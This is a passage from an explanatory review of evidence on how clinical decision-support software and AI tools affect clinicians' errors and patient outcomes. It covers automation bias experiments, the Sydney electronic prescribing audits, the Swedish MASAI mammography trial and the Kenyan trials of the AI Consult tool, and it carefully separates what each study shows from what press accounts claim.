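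Wrong advice can also mislead when it comes from a person. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. Sánchez reports that the advice reduced the doctors' accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. A hospital that replaces a colleague's second opinion with software should therefore compare the software's errors with the colleague's, because a comparison with unaided doctors would attribute to the software mistakes that bad advice from any source would cause.

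### Attempts to reduce the effect

Warnings alone have done little. The prescribing students were clearly told to double-check, and the flight students in Skitka's follow-up saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation. Lyell and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts that exposed people to the system's failures, taught them about automation bias or prompted them to verify, and concluded that these had little success. As a partial exception, Skitka reduced commission errors by teaching students about the two kinds of error.

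In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice still affected doctors who had received 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

Explanations have a poor record of helping people use AI predictions. Jabbour's result is one example, and *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports another, from an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image regions that had influenced the model raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

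Having doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the software's might also help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored three points higher than those who saw it second, but the difference was not significant. The study compared overall scores, so it doesn't show which order protects better against wrong advice.

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* reports that Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that deliberately add friction, so that users have to reflect before they accept a recommendation. These are ideas about what should work, and friction also slows people down when the advice is right.

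### What the pooled experiments show

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

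The first comparison addresses net change, and it shows that decision support in these experiments reduced errors or otherwise improved performance on average. The second bears on whether a person should still be making the decision. A hospital can find that its doctors make fewer mistakes when they use a program, but that the program alone would make even fewer.

In one set of experiments in the analysis, Cabrera and colleagues gave people advice that was right 73% of the time on three tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the advice, so they would have done better to accept all of it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the advice, which was better than either they or the software did alone. The advice reduced total errors on both tasks, even though it was wrong 27% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest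 that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software.

The wider results fit this explanation. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54, although people in those experiments gained more from AI than people in the others. If that pattern holds, more accurate models will remove more human errors, but their users will increasingly reject advice they should have accepted.

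In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro's team updated its analysis with many more experiments, including some with generative AI. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 in the earlier analysis, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may not have grown.

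Individual experiments can differ greatly from these averages. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o raised people's performance by 24 percentage points, and people working with it also outperformed GPT-4o alone. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small and much weaker model, raised people's performance by 16 points. The paper attributes these gains to successful users drawing information out of the model and checking it for errors instead of passively adopting its answers.

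Medical imaging shows a similar benefit over unaided work. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies. With AI, clinicians detected 79% of cancers, up from 66%, and correctly cleared 87% of healthy cases, up from 82%, but the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. In *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, readers found 83% of fractures unaided and 88% with AI, while AI alone found 89%. Only three studies in that analysis tested readers with AI.

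An average over experiments does not estimate the benefit in any particular workplace, because researchers chose the tasks and, in experiments such as Cabrera's, the software's accuracy. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so a hospital or a court could easily see much more benefit than the average, or a loss.

The usual format of these experiments may also understate how well people would perform after some practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro's 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and received no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback.

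Feedback seemed to matter most when participants also saw explanations. With both, the combination of person and AI did better than either alone by 0.30, although the interval around that estimate included zero. With explanations but no feedback, the combination fell short by 0.31. This could explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference overall, since people who never learn the right answer can't learn which explanations to distrust. But Berger and colleagues were comparing results across 74 studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally. Many workplaces resemble the experiments without feedback, because a doctor may never hear what became of a patient and a caseworker may never learn that a rejected claim was valid.

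## Counting prescribing errors before and after computers

Researchers can choose how often software gives wrong advice in a laboratory, but to learn how prescribing software affects the error rate in a hospital, they have to read thousands of real orders and count the mistakes. They have counted new errors more carefully in prescribing than in any other field. The most detailed counts come from Sydney, where a team led by Johanna Westbrook recorded how many errors doctors made and how many of those the software helped cause.

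### What the software does

On a paper chart, a doctor writes the drug, dose, route (such as by mouth or into a vein) and times, and nurses work from that chart. In an electronic prescribing system, the doctor selects a drug on a screen and sees a menu of pre-written orders, such as a 500 mg metformin tablet in the morning after food. The doctor can accept one, edit it or build an order from scratch. Order sets add a group of drugs with one click, and in children's hospitals a calculator works out the dose from the child's weight. Alerts warn about allergies, drug interactions or a drug the patient is already getting.

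The pre-written orders, calculators and alerts are decision support, because they advise the doctor or fill in a choice in advance. The rest of the system is closer to record-keeping. A typed order is always legible, and the software can reject an order that has no dose. Field studies usually measure the whole system, so a fall in errors may result more from legible text and required fields than from decision support.

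### Two Sydney hospitals

Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues (2012) reviewed the charts from 3,291 admissions at two teaching hospitals for *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*. One hospital installed Cerner Millennium on a geriatric ward, while three other wards stayed on paper as controls. The other installed MedChart on a psychiatric ward and a cardiology ward, and had no control wards. Pharmacists from outside the hospitals read the charts daily and classified errors as procedural (orders that were unclear, incomplete or not legally valid) or clinical (orders with mistakes such as the wrong drug, dose or route).

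Prescribing errors fell from 6.25 to 2.12 per admission on the Cerner ward and from 3.62 to 1.46 on the MedChart wards. They also fell by 11% to 20% on the three control wards, but those changes could have been due to chance. The improvement came from procedural errors, which fell by more than 90% at both hospitals. Clinical errors on the wards with the new systems rose from 1.02 to 1.39 per admission.

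*The safety of electronic prescribing* (Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues, 2013), a second paper on the same wards, compared the errors the systems had prevented with the errors they had caused. Pharmacists judged that the software had contributed to 493 of the 1,164 errors in the 629 admissions after the systems arrived. Combining the counts in the two papers gives the following rates.

| Errors per 100 admissions | Procedural | Clinical | All |
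|---|---|---|---|
| On paper | 303 | 102 | 406 |
| With the system, software not involved | 25 | 82 | 107 |
| With the system, software involved | 0 | 78 | 78 |
| Net change | −278 | +58 | −220 |

The systems removed 299 errors per 100 admissions and added 78, a net fall of about 220. The paper's abstract compares 220 errors prevented with 78 generated, but the 220 is already the net figure, so subtracting 78 from it would count the added errors twice.

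Of the 299 errors removed per 100 admissions, about 278 were procedural. Among clinical errors, the systems removed about 21 and added 78. Whether they reduced error therefore depends on whether an illegible or incomplete order counts as an error. There is good reason to count it, because a nurse who misreads a dose can hurt someone. But a hospital that bought the software to improve its doctors' choices of drugs and doses did not get that improvement.

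Many of the added errors were trivial. MedChart scheduled morning doses for 8:00 unless the doctor changed the time, so a doctor who left metformin at 8:00 instead of moving it to the 7:00 breakfast made a timing error. The second paper counts 135 such timing errors that the first leaves out, which is the difference between their totals. Without them, clinical errors still rose, but by 36 per 100 admissions instead of 58.

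Only 11 of the 493 software-related errors were potentially serious. Serious errors of all kinds fell by 44% on the wards with the systems and by 17% on the control wards, which suggests a safety benefit. About two-thirds of the fall on the wards with the systems came from serious procedural errors, which almost disappeared. Serious clinical errors fell by 23% with the systems and 21% on the control wards, so the software probably contributed little to that decrease.

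The evidence on alerts was mixed. MedChart warned about duplicate drugs, and duplicates fell from 0.20 to 0.06 per admission where it was used, while on the Cerner ward they stayed at 0.32. Duplicates also fell on the control wards, though by a smaller proportion. Related research at one of the hospitals found that on ward rounds a senior doctor decided what to prescribe and a junior doctor typed it in. The senior doctor never saw the alerts, and the junior doctor ignored most of them.

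### How reviewers trace an error to the software

Researchers call an error technology-related if the system's design or functions very probably contributed to it. *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation* (Raban, Merchant and colleagues, 2024) describes how two pharmacists, working separately, make this judgement. They first read the patient's record to see how the doctor built the order, such as whether it began as a pre-written order and which weight was entered in the dose calculator. They then enter the same order in a test copy of the system to see what was next to the chosen item on the menu, or what the system fills in if the doctor just presses Enter. If the doctor ordered a drug unrelated to the patient's illness, and a suitable drug is directly above it on the menu, the reviewers conclude that the menu contributed to the error.

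The two reviewers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their disagreements often came from not reading the record closely enough. For example, one reviewer blamed the system for a wrong dose because the child's weight looked mistyped. But the doctor had correctly copied the weight from outdated emergency department notes, so the error was not technology-related.

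The definition leaves out errors that the system failed to prevent. Suppose a doctor stops checking for allergies because the system usually warns about them, and one day it doesn't. Reviewers following this definition would not count this omission error, even though the doctor might not have made it when prescribing on paper. They also cannot detect when a doctor accidentally selects the wrong drug from a menu, if that drug is plausible. Counts of technology-related errors therefore probably understate how many errors the technology adds.

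The reviewers also classify how each error came about. Three mechanisms cover most of the cases in the two adult hospitals.

Selection errors, where the doctor picks the wrong item from a menu, made up 43% of the software-related errors there. One doctor, editing a pre-written order for a salt solution meant for a vein, chose "epidural" from the list of routes, which would have sent it into the space around the spinal cord. A nurse noticed the mistake. Another doctor chose a form of the steroid methylprednisolone that must never go into a vein, and overrode an alert that the drug came in two forms.

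Another 21% were editing errors, which happen when a doctor changes a pre-written order and leaves part of it wrong. One doctor wanted 1 ml of nystatin drops by mouth four times a day, but started from the order at the top of a long menu, which was for a skin cream. The edited order was for 10 ml of cream every four days. The reviewers counted four errors, in the form, dose, route and frequency.

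The remaining large group of errors comes from tasks that did not exist on paper, such as refreshing a screen. A paper chart always shows the latest entries, but two doctors can have the same electronic chart open at once. If one adds a drug and the other places an order without refreshing, the patient can end up with the same drug twice.

Few of these errors come from automation bias. The closest are cases where a doctor accepts a default without checking it. For example, an antibiotic ordered at three in the afternoon might have its first dose set for eight the next morning. Most of the others are slips in operating the software, which the laboratory experiments in which people received wrong advice were not designed to detect.

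Staff had noticed only 13% of the software-related errors before the audit, so a hospital that relies on staff reports would miss most such errors. After learning of the errors, both hospitals changed their systems, for instance by moving commonly used items to the top of long menus.

### A randomised roll-out at a children's hospital

Prescribing for children is harder because doses depend on weight and age. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, followed a Sydney children's hospital as it moved from paper to a Cerner system. They used a stepped-wedge trial, in which every ward gets the system, in random order. The nine wards switched in eight groups, a week apart. Hospital-wide changes affected wards with and without the software, so comparing the two could separate the software's effect from those changes. Pharmacists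 reviewed 35,260 orders, including a further sample from a year later.

| Errors per 100 orders | Paper | First 70 days | One year | Adjusted ratio, one year to paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 6.68 | 7.70 | 6.01 | 0.79 |
| Wrong frequency | 3.27 | 3.12 | 1.77 | 0.47 |
| Wrong route | 2.07 | 2.37 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Duplicate drug | 1.45 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.48 |
| All clinical errors | 14.52 | 17.58 | 11.73 | 0.64 |
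| Potentially harmful errors | 3.66 | 4.85 | 3.36 | 0.93 |

In the first 70 days, the overall rate of clinical errors did not clearly change (adjusted rate ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.21), but errors that could have harmed the child rose by 62% (interval 28% to 104%). Doctors and nurses said in interviews that they were inexperienced with the system and found it hard to use, although training had been compulsory. Paperwork again improved quickly, with procedural errors falling by 35%.

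A year after the switch, clinical errors were 36% lower than with paper prescribing. By then no ward in the study still used paper, so the comparison had no control group, and other changes at the hospital that year could have contributed to the fall. The 36% figure is adjusted for the children's ages and for differences between wards and patients; the raw rate fell by 19%.

Most of the improvement was in less dangerous errors. Potentially harmful errors were only 7% below the paper level, with an interval from 28% below to 19% above, and duplicate orders were still 48% above it. Westbrook and colleagues think a hospital may need a year to see the benefits, which is consistent with two earlier studies that found no improvement at six and nine months. But their results fit equally well with a hospital that reduced its minor errors while its potentially harmful errors only returned to about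 the paper level.

A panel of clinicians also reviewed the records behind the potentially harmful errors to determine whether children had been harmed. It linked 14 errors on paper and 26 in the first 70 days to actual harm, or 1.45 and 1.55 per 1,000 orders. These rates are nearly the same, but with so few cases, a substantial change in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The panel's figures do not cover the one-year sample.

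During the same trial, observers watched 284 nurses prepare and give 4,555 doses. *Stepped-Wedge Cluster RCT to Assess the Effects of an Electronic Medication System*, by Westbrook, Li and colleagues, reports no clear change in nurses' errors overall, but 29% more errors with intravenous infusions and 38% more with intravenous injections. This is probably because the system made doctors specify how to give the drug, for example as a single quick dose, and nurses often gave it differently. Some of these errors may therefore be old practices that counted as errors only once orders became more specific.

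### Four years later

*Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) draws on the same hospital's records. Among errors with the potential for moderate or worse harm, 31.3% were technology-related in the first 70 days after the switch, 25.8% at one year and 43.4% at four years. Of the 26 errors rated "major" at four years, the second-highest rating, 21 were technology-related.

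In this study, the rate of technology-related errors fell from 1.47 per 100 orders in the first 70 days after the system was introduced to 0.87 at one year, then rose to 1.11 at four years. After adjustment, the four-year rate was 20% below the rate in the first 70 days, a difference small enough to be chance. The rise between year one and year four could also be chance, since a simple test on the raw counts, ignoring the grouping of orders by patient and ward, falls just short of significance. Some summaries wrongly say that the error rate had returned to its level before the system, but the study had no paper baseline, and the rate of technology-related errors on paper is zero by definition.

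The growing share of technology-related errors does not necessarily mean that the system was getting more dangerous, because the share also grows when other errors decline. The trial used the same harm ratings, so its count for the paper period can be compared with the later counts.

| Moderate-or-worse errors per 100 orders | All | Technology-related | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 3.66 | 0 | 3.66 |
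| First 70 days | 4.70 | 1.47 | 3.23 |
| One year | 3.37 | 0.87 | 2.50 |
| Four years | 2.57 | 1.11 | 1.45 |

On these figures, in the first 70 days the system removed 0.4 errors per 100 orders and added 1.5. At one year it removed 1.2 and added 0.9, and at four years it removed 2.2 and added 1.1. The added errors cancelled half the benefit in the fourth year, but the total was still about 30% lower than with paper orders. Major errors had fallen from 5.0 to 2.5 per 1,000 orders by then, and four-fifths of those remaining were technology-related.

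These are raw rates from different groups of children, with no control wards after the first weeks. The four-year sample comes from June to September 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the patients may have been unusual. The hospital also had four years to improve its prescribing in other ways. The table therefore doesn't prove that the software caused the fall, but it makes it hard to argue from the 43.4% that prescribing had become more dangerous.

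The study also suggests that experience alone does not eliminate technology-related errors. Errors from using paper and computer side by side fell after the roll-out, when staff no longer had to copy old charts into the system. But the most common cause in all three periods was new ways of working, such as ordering without looking at the updated chart, and the rate of these errors did not change significantly. Raban and colleagues point out that new junior doctors arrive every year, and that managers who rely on complaints and incident reports can't tell which faults are frequent. When pharmacists re-entered the 428 orders with technology-related errors in the 2021 version of the system, it had safeguards against only about a third of the errors.

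Switching on an alert might not prevent the hospital's duplicate orders, because such alerts fire constantly for combinations that doctors intend, and doctors learn to dismiss them. An alert would also miss duplicates when one of the two orders is on a paper chart.

### The largest falls, and what reviews find

*An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Hernandez, Majoul and colleagues, 2015) found a much bigger improvement. The share of drug orders with an error on a Paris orthopaedic ward fell from 30.1% to 2.4% after the ward introduced electronic prescribing. Of the 479 errors in paper orders, 433 were unclear orders or orders with no dose or route. All of these disappeared because the software rejected orders with those fields empty. The study did not check for dangerous drug combinations or allergies.

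Duplicate orders rose from 0.4% to 1.8% of all orders and made up 25 of the 33 remaining errors. Anaesthetists prescribed intravenous painkillers for the first 24 hours after surgery and oral ones for the days after. They sometimes started both at once, even though the software warned about duplicates. Nurses on this ward caught the duplicates before they reached patients and gave only one of the two.

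The ward introduced a routine pharmacist check of every order at the same time as the software, so the study could not separate their effects. Pharmacists can have a large effect by themselves. *Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting for Children and Young People* reports that giving pharmacists a direct part in writing up medicines prevented about one error for every two patients at a hospital that already had electronic prescribing. The Paris observations also covered only two days before the change and two after.

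Most reviews have found fewer errors with electronic prescribing. *The impact of health information technology on prescribing errors in hospitals* (Devin, Cleary and Cullinan, 2020) compared electronic with paper prescribing in 35 studies and found a median odds ratio of 0.24. In a hospital where 20% of orders contained an error, that would reduce the rate to about 6%. All but one of the studies reported a lower error rate, though in seven the difference was not statistically significant. Thirty-one studies found errors generated by the technology, most often duplicates and selection errors. Several of the other four relied on voluntary reports or looked at a single type of drug, so they would probably have missed such errors.

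Systems with decision support did better in this review. Among the more comprehensive systems, the median odds ratio was 0.16 with decision support and 0.65 without it. However, only three studies were in the group without decision support, and hospitals that bought it may have differed in other ways.

Results for children are less uniform. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* reports on 15 studies of medication errors in children. Nine found significant reductions, four found reductions that could have been due to chance, and two found small increases. One study of children's care found that more patients died after the switch to computers. Devin and colleagues attribute the deaths in one such study, from a children's intensive care unit, to the system's disruption of the staff's work.

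Randomised trials suggest a smaller benefit. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* reports a 15% reduction in medication errors after excluding three of its 12 trials because their results differed so much from the rest. With all 12 included, the reduction was 30%. The trials tested prescribing systems but also insulin calculators, reminders to prescribe statins and a course for doctors, so neither number estimates the effect of electronic prescribing alone.

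### Definitions, controls and harm

The gap between a 36% fall at the children's hospital and a 92% fall in Paris probably reflects what the researchers counted more than the software. A study that counts missing fields will find a large improvement, because software can make missing fields impossible, while one that counts wrong doses will find a modest improvement. Even Westbrook's team used different scales in its two projects, so their rates of "serious" errors are not comparable. In the adult hospitals, a "moderate" error was one likely to cause lasting loss of function, a longer stay or surgery, while at the children's hospital the same point on the scale meant temporary harm that needed treatment.

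All these studies rely on reviewers to judge what counts as an error. That standard is less reliable than the one in simulated prescribing, where the experimenters know which drug is dangerous because they included it deliberately. Reviewers can also see whether an order is on paper or on a screen, so those who expect computers to reduce errors, or to cause them, could be biased without noticing.

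Most of the studies have no controls either. Of the 35 in Devin's review, 22 compared a period before the software with a period after it, and only two had a low risk of bias. Errors can fall without new software, as they did by 11% to 20% on the control wards in the first Sydney study. A change of that size could not explain the falls of more than 55% in total errors on the wards with the new systems, but it could explain much of a smaller fall. The children's hospital trial had proper controls, but only during the weeks when staff were still learning the system. For the later years, when a hospital would hope to see the benefit, there is only a before-and-after comparison.

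Few studies measure harm, and Devin and colleagues did not examine it in their review. Harm is expensive to measure because clinicians have to reconstruct each case from the patient's notes. It is also rare. At the rate of harm in the children's hospital, a study would need nearly 70,000 orders on paper and as many on the computer to have a good chance of detecting a 36% fall, even if it treated every order as independent. The trial had 9,635 orders on paper and 16,734 on the computer.

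## Randomised trials that follow patients

The Sydney trial of electronic prescribing recorded too few cases of harm to show whether children were any safer. Other researchers have designed trials to measure patient outcomes in breast screening in Sweden, primary care in Kenya and kidney injury care in the United States. In each trial, patients were randomly assigned to clinicians with or without the software. The groups otherwise differed only by chance, so the difference in outcomes estimates the software's net effect, including the effect of errors that no reviewer thought to look for.

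### Breast screening in Sweden

Clinics used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, long before the current generation of AI. Two large American studies, by Joshua Fenton's team in 2007 and Constance Lehman's in 2015, compared mammograms read with and without it and found little or no benefit. Both were observational, so the clinics that used the software may have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

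The Swedish trial, MASAI, tested a modern system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on 105,934 women who entered the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. For the other half, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists to look at.

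The AI's marks are decision support, but its sorting of the mammograms is closer to automation, because the score determined how many radiologists read each one. For most women, the trial compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists, so it can't show how much a single radiologist gains from seeing the marks.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Radiologists missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others were too small to see or had not yet formed. The count therefore includes more than errors, but it rises when radiologists miss more tumours. It also provides a ground truth that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the mammogram.

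| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers set the limit at 20% more interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because the whole confidence interval lies below 1.20. But the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, or from about one fewer for every 1,600 women screened to one more for every 3,200.

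The trial supports the conclusion that hospitals can use AI to save a great deal of radiologists' time without a large rise in missed cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* puts the saving at 44% of the reading work. The trial doesn't support AusDoc's headline, which credits AI with a 12% cut in interval cancers, or the "significant decreases" that Hall (2026) describes in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*. If screening were equally good with and without AI, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about four trials out of ten.

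The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret. Calculating from the percentages gives about 338 cancers found by screening with AI and 262 without. This 29% increase matches Lund University's figure. If the 76 extra cancers would all soon have caused symptoms, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years.

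Finding a slow-growing cancer early can still help if it would have become dangerous later. But some cancers would never cause harm in a woman's lifetime, and finding one, which doctors call overdiagnosis, may lead to unnecessary surgery. Overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity, because a harmless cancer counts as a success if screening finds it but never appears as an interval cancer if screening misses it. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%.

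There is some evidence against widespread overdiagnosis. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which doctors most often suspect of being harmless. The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer of the more aggressive subtypes, 43 compared with 59, though Gommers and colleagues report these counts only to describe the results, not to test for a difference. None of this rules out overdiagnosis, since some small invasive tumours are harmless too. Later screening rounds should help settle the dispute. If AI only brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women next time, and the totals in the two groups should move closer.

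Specificity was the same in both groups, so the radiologists using AI did not call back more healthy women. In the laboratory, false suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. False marks may also have misled some radiologists in Sweden, but if so, the system helped avoid about as many false alarms as it caused.

### A safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. In 2025 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. When an officer completes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the tool sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. It then shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate concerns that the officer can choose to read, or red for serious ones. The officer has to acknowledge a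 red alert before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, one of the officers, describes seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said it was "something I would have missed on any other day."

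Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool in early 2025. Penda randomly chose which officers in each clinic would have it, and Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without it. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which officers had used AI. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without.

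The doctors could judge only what the officers had written. Suppose an officer asks a mother whether her child has been vomiting but doesn't write down the answer. A doctor reading the notes will think the officer forgot to ask. If the tool reminds the officer to record the answer, the apparent error disappears, although the child gets the same care. By the end of the study, officers with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. Errors fell most in taking the patient's history, by 32%, and this is also where longer notes would make the most difference to a reader.

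Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors, a larger reduction than in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may apply, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start working towards it. The officers had been revising their notes to meet one language model's criteria, and another language model then rated them.

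Longer notes probably don't account for the whole improvement. Officers with the tool also prescribed fewer inappropriate medicines, and prescriptions are in the record however brief the notes are. In visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, diagnostic errors fell by 32%, twice the overall reduction. The doctors who reviewed the visits often disagreed about whether one contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29), but random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis, which is a reason for caution, although the doctors did not know which group each note came from.

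Patients in both groups did about equally well. About a week later, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of the patients for this follow-up. Whether patients look for care elsewhere is also a poor measure of the quality of their care. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), probably because they had come hoping for medicine.

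### The Kenyan trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of outcomes, run at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or a death. Kenyan family doctors reviewed each possible failure without knowing whether the officer had used the tool.

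Treatment failed for 102 of the 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). Before adjustment, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, they were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why the adjustment reversed the result, but the likely reason is that the two groups had different proportions of patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most officers had the tool, the tool group can have more failures even if the tool helps.

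| | Patients with the tool | Failures | Patients without the tool | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 1,000 | 30 (3.0%) | 400 | 16 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 400 | 3 (0.75%) | 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 1,400 | 33 (2.4%) | 1,400 | 26 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients in the tool group were at the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The 2025 study largely avoided the problem by dividing the officers within each clinic into groups with and without the tool.

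The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is uncertain because it depends on a statistical model and only 196 failures. Some clinics also provided little basis for comparison. Kawangware, for instance, had 329 patients in the tool group and 24 in the other. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

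Press accounts of the trial use different figures. Michigan Public reported the adjusted decrease, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Some officers without the tool had probably used it before, since the earlier study, at the same network, ended four days before the trial began. If they had learned from the tool, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

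The doctors on the panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and officers with the tool again did better. Their odds of making an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and their odds of choosing an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the researchers found no clear improvement when they checked particular practices, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics or whether officers diagnosed high blood pressure. Among the feverish patients checked, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it. Some of these comparisons included few patients and could have missed a real benefit, but the results don't support the large improvement in the ratings.

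### What the officers did with the alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Eleven of the 42 were in the worst category. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officer's decision about the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

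These officers show little sign of following advice blindly. If they fully followed unsafe advice as often as other advice, they would have done so about eight times in 1,000 red alerts. More was lost when they followed sound advice only in part or not at all, which left old errors in place.

The review covered only red alerts, so it could not count omission errors. Korom and colleagues describe three cases in the earlier study where the tool failed to suggest a safer course. In one, a woman in the first three months of pregnancy received a medicine unsafe at that stage. Staff in that study reported no case in which the tool's advice created a new danger, but staff reports catch only a fraction of errors, as the audit at the two Sydney hospitals showed.

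Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. One of its much stronger successors would presumably give unsafe advice less often and detect more problems. But it might not help patients much more, because GPT-4o's advice in red alerts was already mostly sound and the officers fully followed only about a fifth of it.

### Kidney alerts in American hospitals

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients, and doctors often miss it because it causes no symptoms at first. But it raises the level of creatinine, a waste product that laboratories measure routinely, so software can detect it easily. Many hospitals have introduced alerts for it.

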